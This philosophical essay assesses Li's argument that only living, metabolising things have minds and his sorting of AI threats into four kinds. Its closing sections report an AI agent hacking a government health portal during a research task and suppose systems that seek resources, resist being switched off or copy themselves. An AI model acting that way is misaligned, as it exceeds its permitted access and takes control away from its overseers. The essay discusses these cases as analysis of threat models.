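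In his recent theory the dividing line is the nervous system. According to Cooperman, a bumblebee's tiny ganglia are enough for consciousness, but a philodendron has none. (She ends her essay by calling consciousness "shared with all living beings", which contradicts what she has just reported.)

If Damasio is right, bacteria are alive but have no minds, so life is not sufficient for mind. Li therefore cannot accept both this view and the strong continuity his reviewers attribute to him. He could remove the contradiction by using "mind" for everything Damasio calls cognition, which would make the disagreement about bacteria mostly verbal. But having a mind in this broad sense would not imply feeling anything, so he would still need to distinguish minds that feel from minds that don't.

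Liu and colleagues do not report where Li draws either line, and the sources they list for him support different answers. Panksepp studied emotions in the brains of mammals, while Jonas held that anything with a metabolism, and so every cell, has an interest in continuing to exist.

Li would do better to adopt Damasio's view that purposes begin with cells and feelings with nervous systems, as Thompson also held in 2007. He could still claim that consciousness serves life, and even that only living things have it, if he can find a separate argument for the second claim. He would have to give up the claim that every living thing has a mind, at least in Damasio's sense. He would also have to explain what a nervous system does, beyond regulating a body, that makes the body feel.

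## Li's case against minds in computers

Li uses the link between life and mind to argue against the idea of an AI singularity, a hypothetical future point at which AI surpasses human intelligence in every domain. According to Liu and colleagues, people who believe in the singularity expect general-purpose AI to become super-AI after that point and perhaps endanger human existence. Li thinks these believers misunderstand what minds are.

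He gives two arguments against them, which depend on how intelligence relates to mind, mind to life, and life to metabolism. Liu and colleagues report little more than his main claims, that mind is not equivalent to intelligence and that computation cannot realise metabolism, so the steps here are partly a reconstruction. The argument from intelligence runs:

1. Progress in AI is progress in intelligence, the ability to solve problems and achieve goals.
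2. Intelligence is not the same thing as mind.
3. So making a machine more intelligent does not by itself give it a mind.

The argument from metabolism runs:

1. Only living things have minds.
2. Every living thing has a metabolism.
3. Computation cannot realise a metabolism.
4. So no machine has a mind just because of the computations it performs.

The argument from metabolism is much more ambitious. If it works, software can't have a mind however intelligent it becomes.

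### Intelligence without a mind

Most people would accept that intelligence and mind are different, at least if having a mind involves being conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system. An ant that learns its way home across a desert is arguably behaving intelligently, whether or not it feels anything. Seth thinks people confuse the two because they know they are conscious themselves and regard language and reasoning as specially human, so they assume a machine that talks well is conscious too.

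But two things can be different and still occur together. Boiling isn't the same as being hot, yet water will boil if it gets hot enough. Seth allows that some forms of intelligence might need consciousness, in which case a machine could not acquire them without becoming conscious. Li's argument shows only that nobody should assume that intelligence requires consciousness.

A more serious problem is that the singularity is about intelligence. If intelligence doesn't require a mind, a machine could surpass people in every domain without having one. Li's distinction therefore makes the singularity easier to believe in, if anything. It does undermine the further idea that such a machine would be a new kind of creature with a life of its own.

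Li could reply that some kinds of intelligence need a living body. Seth takes this possibility seriously, and cites the biologist Michael Levin, who thinks living material has abilities that silicon may never match. But Seth also points out that a good enough simulation of intelligence may be intelligence. For example, a program that imitates a chess player well enough to checkmate its opponent has won a game of chess. Li would also be predicting a permanent limit to what AI can do, and such predictions have often been wrong.

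### Can a computer metabolise?

A program that models every chemical reaction in a yeast cell could calculate how much sugar the cell takes up and how much alcohol it gives off, but the program wouldn't use up any sugar or make any alcohol. Seth makes the same point about storms: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." He thinks metabolism, like digestion, necessarily involves particular materials, so no calculation can amount to it.

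Computer hardware doesn't metabolise either. It takes in electricity and gives off heat, but it doesn't build or repair its own chips. Seth compares computers with car factories, which turn raw materials into cars but not into factories.

So Li is right that computation cannot realise metabolism. The claim that every living thing has a metabolism needs only a small correction, because a frozen embryo has almost none until someone thaws it. Li could say instead that living things need just the capacity for metabolism.

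Neither point is likely to persuade people who believe in machine minds, because they don't think a mind needs a metabolism. They think mind is more like arithmetic than digestion, and a computer that simulates adding two numbers really adds them. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that only living things have minds, and Li's account of how minds serve organisms does not establish that claim.

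### The functionalist reply

Functionalists think a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Wang and Ma (2023), two philosophers at Xiamen University, use this view in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* to defend the possibility of conscious machines. They do not name Li, but if they are right, his claim that only living things have minds is false.

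Their example is a mousetrap. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it is made of wood, steel or plastic. Likewise, they say, pain is whatever state is caused by bodily injury and has the right effects on behaviour and other mental states. That state could be activity in certain nerve fibres in people, something slightly different in dogs, and an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

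Wang and Ma argue that people could not share feelings with one another, or with animals of other species, unless different bodies could be in the same mental states. That may be true, but people and dogs both have neurons, blood and a metabolism, so the fact that both can feel pain is little evidence that something without any of these could.

The mousetrap example also supports Li's case more than Wang and Ma seem to notice. One can build a mousetrap from many materials, but a computer model of a mousetrap can't catch a mouse. To get from multiple realisability to conscious software, a functionalist must also claim that the role of a mental state is computational. Philosophers call this further claim computational functionalism, and Li can reject it while accepting that pain might occur in many kinds of body. A functionalist could answer that a robot that detects heat and pulls its arm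 out of a fire is doing something real, not just modelling it. That's a fair reply, though it leaves open whether the robot feels the heat.

A better argument for functionalism starts with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. She would keep talking and behaving as before. If she ended up without consciousness, it must either have vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or have faded while she kept insisting that she felt fine. Both seem unlikely, so defenders conclude that she would still be conscious with a silicon brain.

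Wang Huaping, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026), objects that no silicon part could do everything a neuron does. Seth agrees and gives examples. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to keep harmful chemicals from building up inside them, a problem that silicon doesn't have.

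These facts make the thought experiment much less persuasive, because people have to judge what would happen with parts that may be impossible to make. But the facts don't show that the missing chemistry matters to the mind. A functionalist can say that firing to protect itself only helps a neuron stay alive and isn't part of what produces a mind.

Wang Huaping tries to show that the chemistry does matter. He thinks consciousness is a form of "mortal computation", which depends so closely on particular hardware that it ends when the hardware fails. A system that computes this way constantly uses energy, has settings that suit only its own hardware, and wears out. He finds all three features in consciousness: the brain uses much less energy under deep anaesthesia, every experience belongs to one particular subject, and consciousness weakens with disease and ends with death.

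The comparison is loose. An old car engine burns fuel, wears in its own way and eventually breaks down, but nobody thinks it is conscious. Even if Wang Huaping is right, his argument shows only that consciousness needs special hardware, not that it needs life. A chip that learned to exploit its own manufacturing flaws might be mortal in his sense without growing or repairing itself.

### Seth's more cautious case

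Seth is one of the best-known defenders of a position close to Li's. He calls it biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This view would fit Li's thesis well if Li gave up the claim that every living thing has a mind.

Like Li, Seth starts from predictive processing. The brain predicts the body's state as well as the outside world, and it predicts the body mainly to control it. A prediction about blood sugar, for instance, works partly as a target. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas seeing a table gives us a sense of an object in space. He then notes that regulation continues below the level of the brain, since every neuron has to keep itself alive.

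Seth connects these levels using the free energy principle, the theory that anything that continues to exist must keep itself within a limited range of states, and that living things do this by minimising something like prediction error. If the theory is right, one principle may describe both how a cell metabolises and how a brain perceives. Seth concludes that the predictions behind experience may be inseparable from the chemistry of staying alive.

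This last step is the weakest, and Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute the principle and what it implies about self-production. Two things can fit the same equation without one needing the other, as a swinging pendulum and an electrical circuit do. Even so, Seth gives Li a reason to think that staying alive has something to do with feeling in particular, which the argument from metabolism does not.

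Seth's conclusion is also narrower. He allows that some aspects of mind might be computational even if consciousness isn't, so a computer might remember or plan without feeling anything. Li can't allow this if remembering and planning are enough for a mind. He would do better to say that computers lack consciousness, or to explain which other part of the mind they lack.

Li is also more confident than Seth. In Liu and colleagues' report, Li says flatly that computation cannot realise metabolism, and that the AI threat some people fear "lacks a solid theoretical basis". Seth says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether", and describes several scenarios in which consciousness is computational. In his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he also says only that consciousness is "more likely" a property of life than of computation. Seth's caution seems right, given how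 little anyone knows about what produces consciousness.

### Machines that are alive

The argument from metabolism excludes minds that consist only of software, but not all artificial minds, because a metabolism need not have a natural origin. If chemists built a cell from scratch that took in nutrients and rebuilt its own membrane, it would meet Li's criteria for life. Seth accepts this consequence and says that conscious AI would have to be living AI, though not necessarily carbon-based.

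An ordinary robot wouldn't qualify, even if it recharged its own battery and avoided damage. Seth grants that such a robot could have a real form of homeostasis, but it would not produce itself.

Brain organoids, small clumps of living brain tissue grown from stem cells, are a harder case. Some researchers hope to compute with them. Luo, Xie and Ma say in *Philosophical Reflection and Ethical Governance of Organoid Intelligence* that this technology blurs the line between living and nonliving things, and between natural and artificial intelligence. The cells in an organoid metabolise, so Li's argument gives no reason to deny that it has a mind. He might still deny it because organoids typically have no body with which to perceive and act, and he thinks perception and action evolved together.

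Adding living cells to a computer wouldn't be enough either. Yeast in a jar next to a server would metabolise while the server computed, but this would hardly give the server a mind. The metabolism has to contribute to the mind, and Li needs to explain how. Seth's example of neurons that fire to protect themselves is at least the start of an explanation.

### Four kinds of threat

Li sorts the threats from AI into four kinds, which differ mainly in what AI is and how it relates to people:

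| Threat | What AI is | What people are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental | A tool | Ordinary biological humans |
| Adaptive | A workforce that replaces people | Ordinary biological humans |
| Conceptual | Something people merge with | Still essentially biological, but fused with AI |
| Existential | An independent form of life, superior to humans | Rivals who may lose the earth's resources and die out |

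Li uses his argument from metabolism to dispute the claim that AI is an existential threat. He thinks people who fear this are treating AI too much like a human being. In his view, software cannot be a competing form of life because it has no body to feed and nothing to gain from owning the earth.

Li can reject the singularity and still include a "technological singularity society" among his three possible futures because technology could surpass human abilities, as it does in that society, without coming to life. In *Post-human Social Landscapes and Artificial Intelligence*, Li and Wang (2020) distinguish the three futures by how people and technology change each other, and observe that AI has shaken the old humanist belief in a fixed human nature.

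In their 2026 conversation, six Zhejiang scholars are less dismissive of the dangers. Luo and colleagues contrast hopeful stories about the singularity and human enhancement with the fear that AI's values won't match human ones. They also want researchers to use neuroscientific theories to find measurable signs of consciousness in machines. These are joint conclusions, but the passage on the singularity may well reflect Li's contribution, because it discusses "techno-cultural trends" much as Li and Wang did in 2020. If it does, he now gives some weight to a danger that doesn't depend on AI being alive.

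### Harm without a mind

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it accessed public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, described officials as furious about the delay.

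If Li is right, this agent got into the files without having a mind. The breach doesn't settle whether he is right, because one can explain it by the agent's abilities and access without deciding whether the agent felt or wanted anything.

Li could classify the breach as an instrumental threat, and that fits reasonably well. But people usually think tools do harm because someone misuses them or because they break. An agent that hacks a government website while doing health research is a tool that chooses its own methods, and Li's category would have to include such tools.

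The greater difficulty is his claim that the most serious fears about AI come from treating it as human. That is true of the fear that a machine will resent its makers, but not of every serious fear. A system may be better able to achieve a goal people gave it if it has more money or computing power, or if nobody can switch it off. It could do enormous damage in getting these advantages, even if it isn't alive and doesn't care about its own survival. Xie (2025) draws a similar distinction in the title of an article, *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*.

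Li's classification hides this possibility because it defines the existential threat by what AI is rather than by what happens to people. If a lifeless machine killed everyone, he would have to call that an instrumental threat. One breach of a statistics portal is very weak evidence that anything like this will happen, but it shows that an AI agent can cross a boundary during an ordinary task. Li's argument about metabolism gives no reason to think that more capable agents couldn't do the same on a larger scale.

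Some writers accept much of Li's contrast between organisms and machines but still worry that machines could become more like organisms. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, says that living things use energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems pursue only goals that others assign. Yet he thinks digital systems could develop a strong form of biological agency, and that this is a more likely and nearer danger than superintelligence. Li would have to reply that no digital system could have such agency without a metabolism. But a program that copied itself and defended its access to electricity could be dangerous even if Li were right that it was not alive.

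The Medicare breach does not count against the rest of Li's view on threats. AI can still replace workers, and merging with it can still change what people think a human being is. Li may also be right that today's systems are not a rival species. If they have no minds, people need not worry about making them suffer or weigh their interests against human ones. Seth thinks conscious AI would create both problems and that nobody should try to build it.
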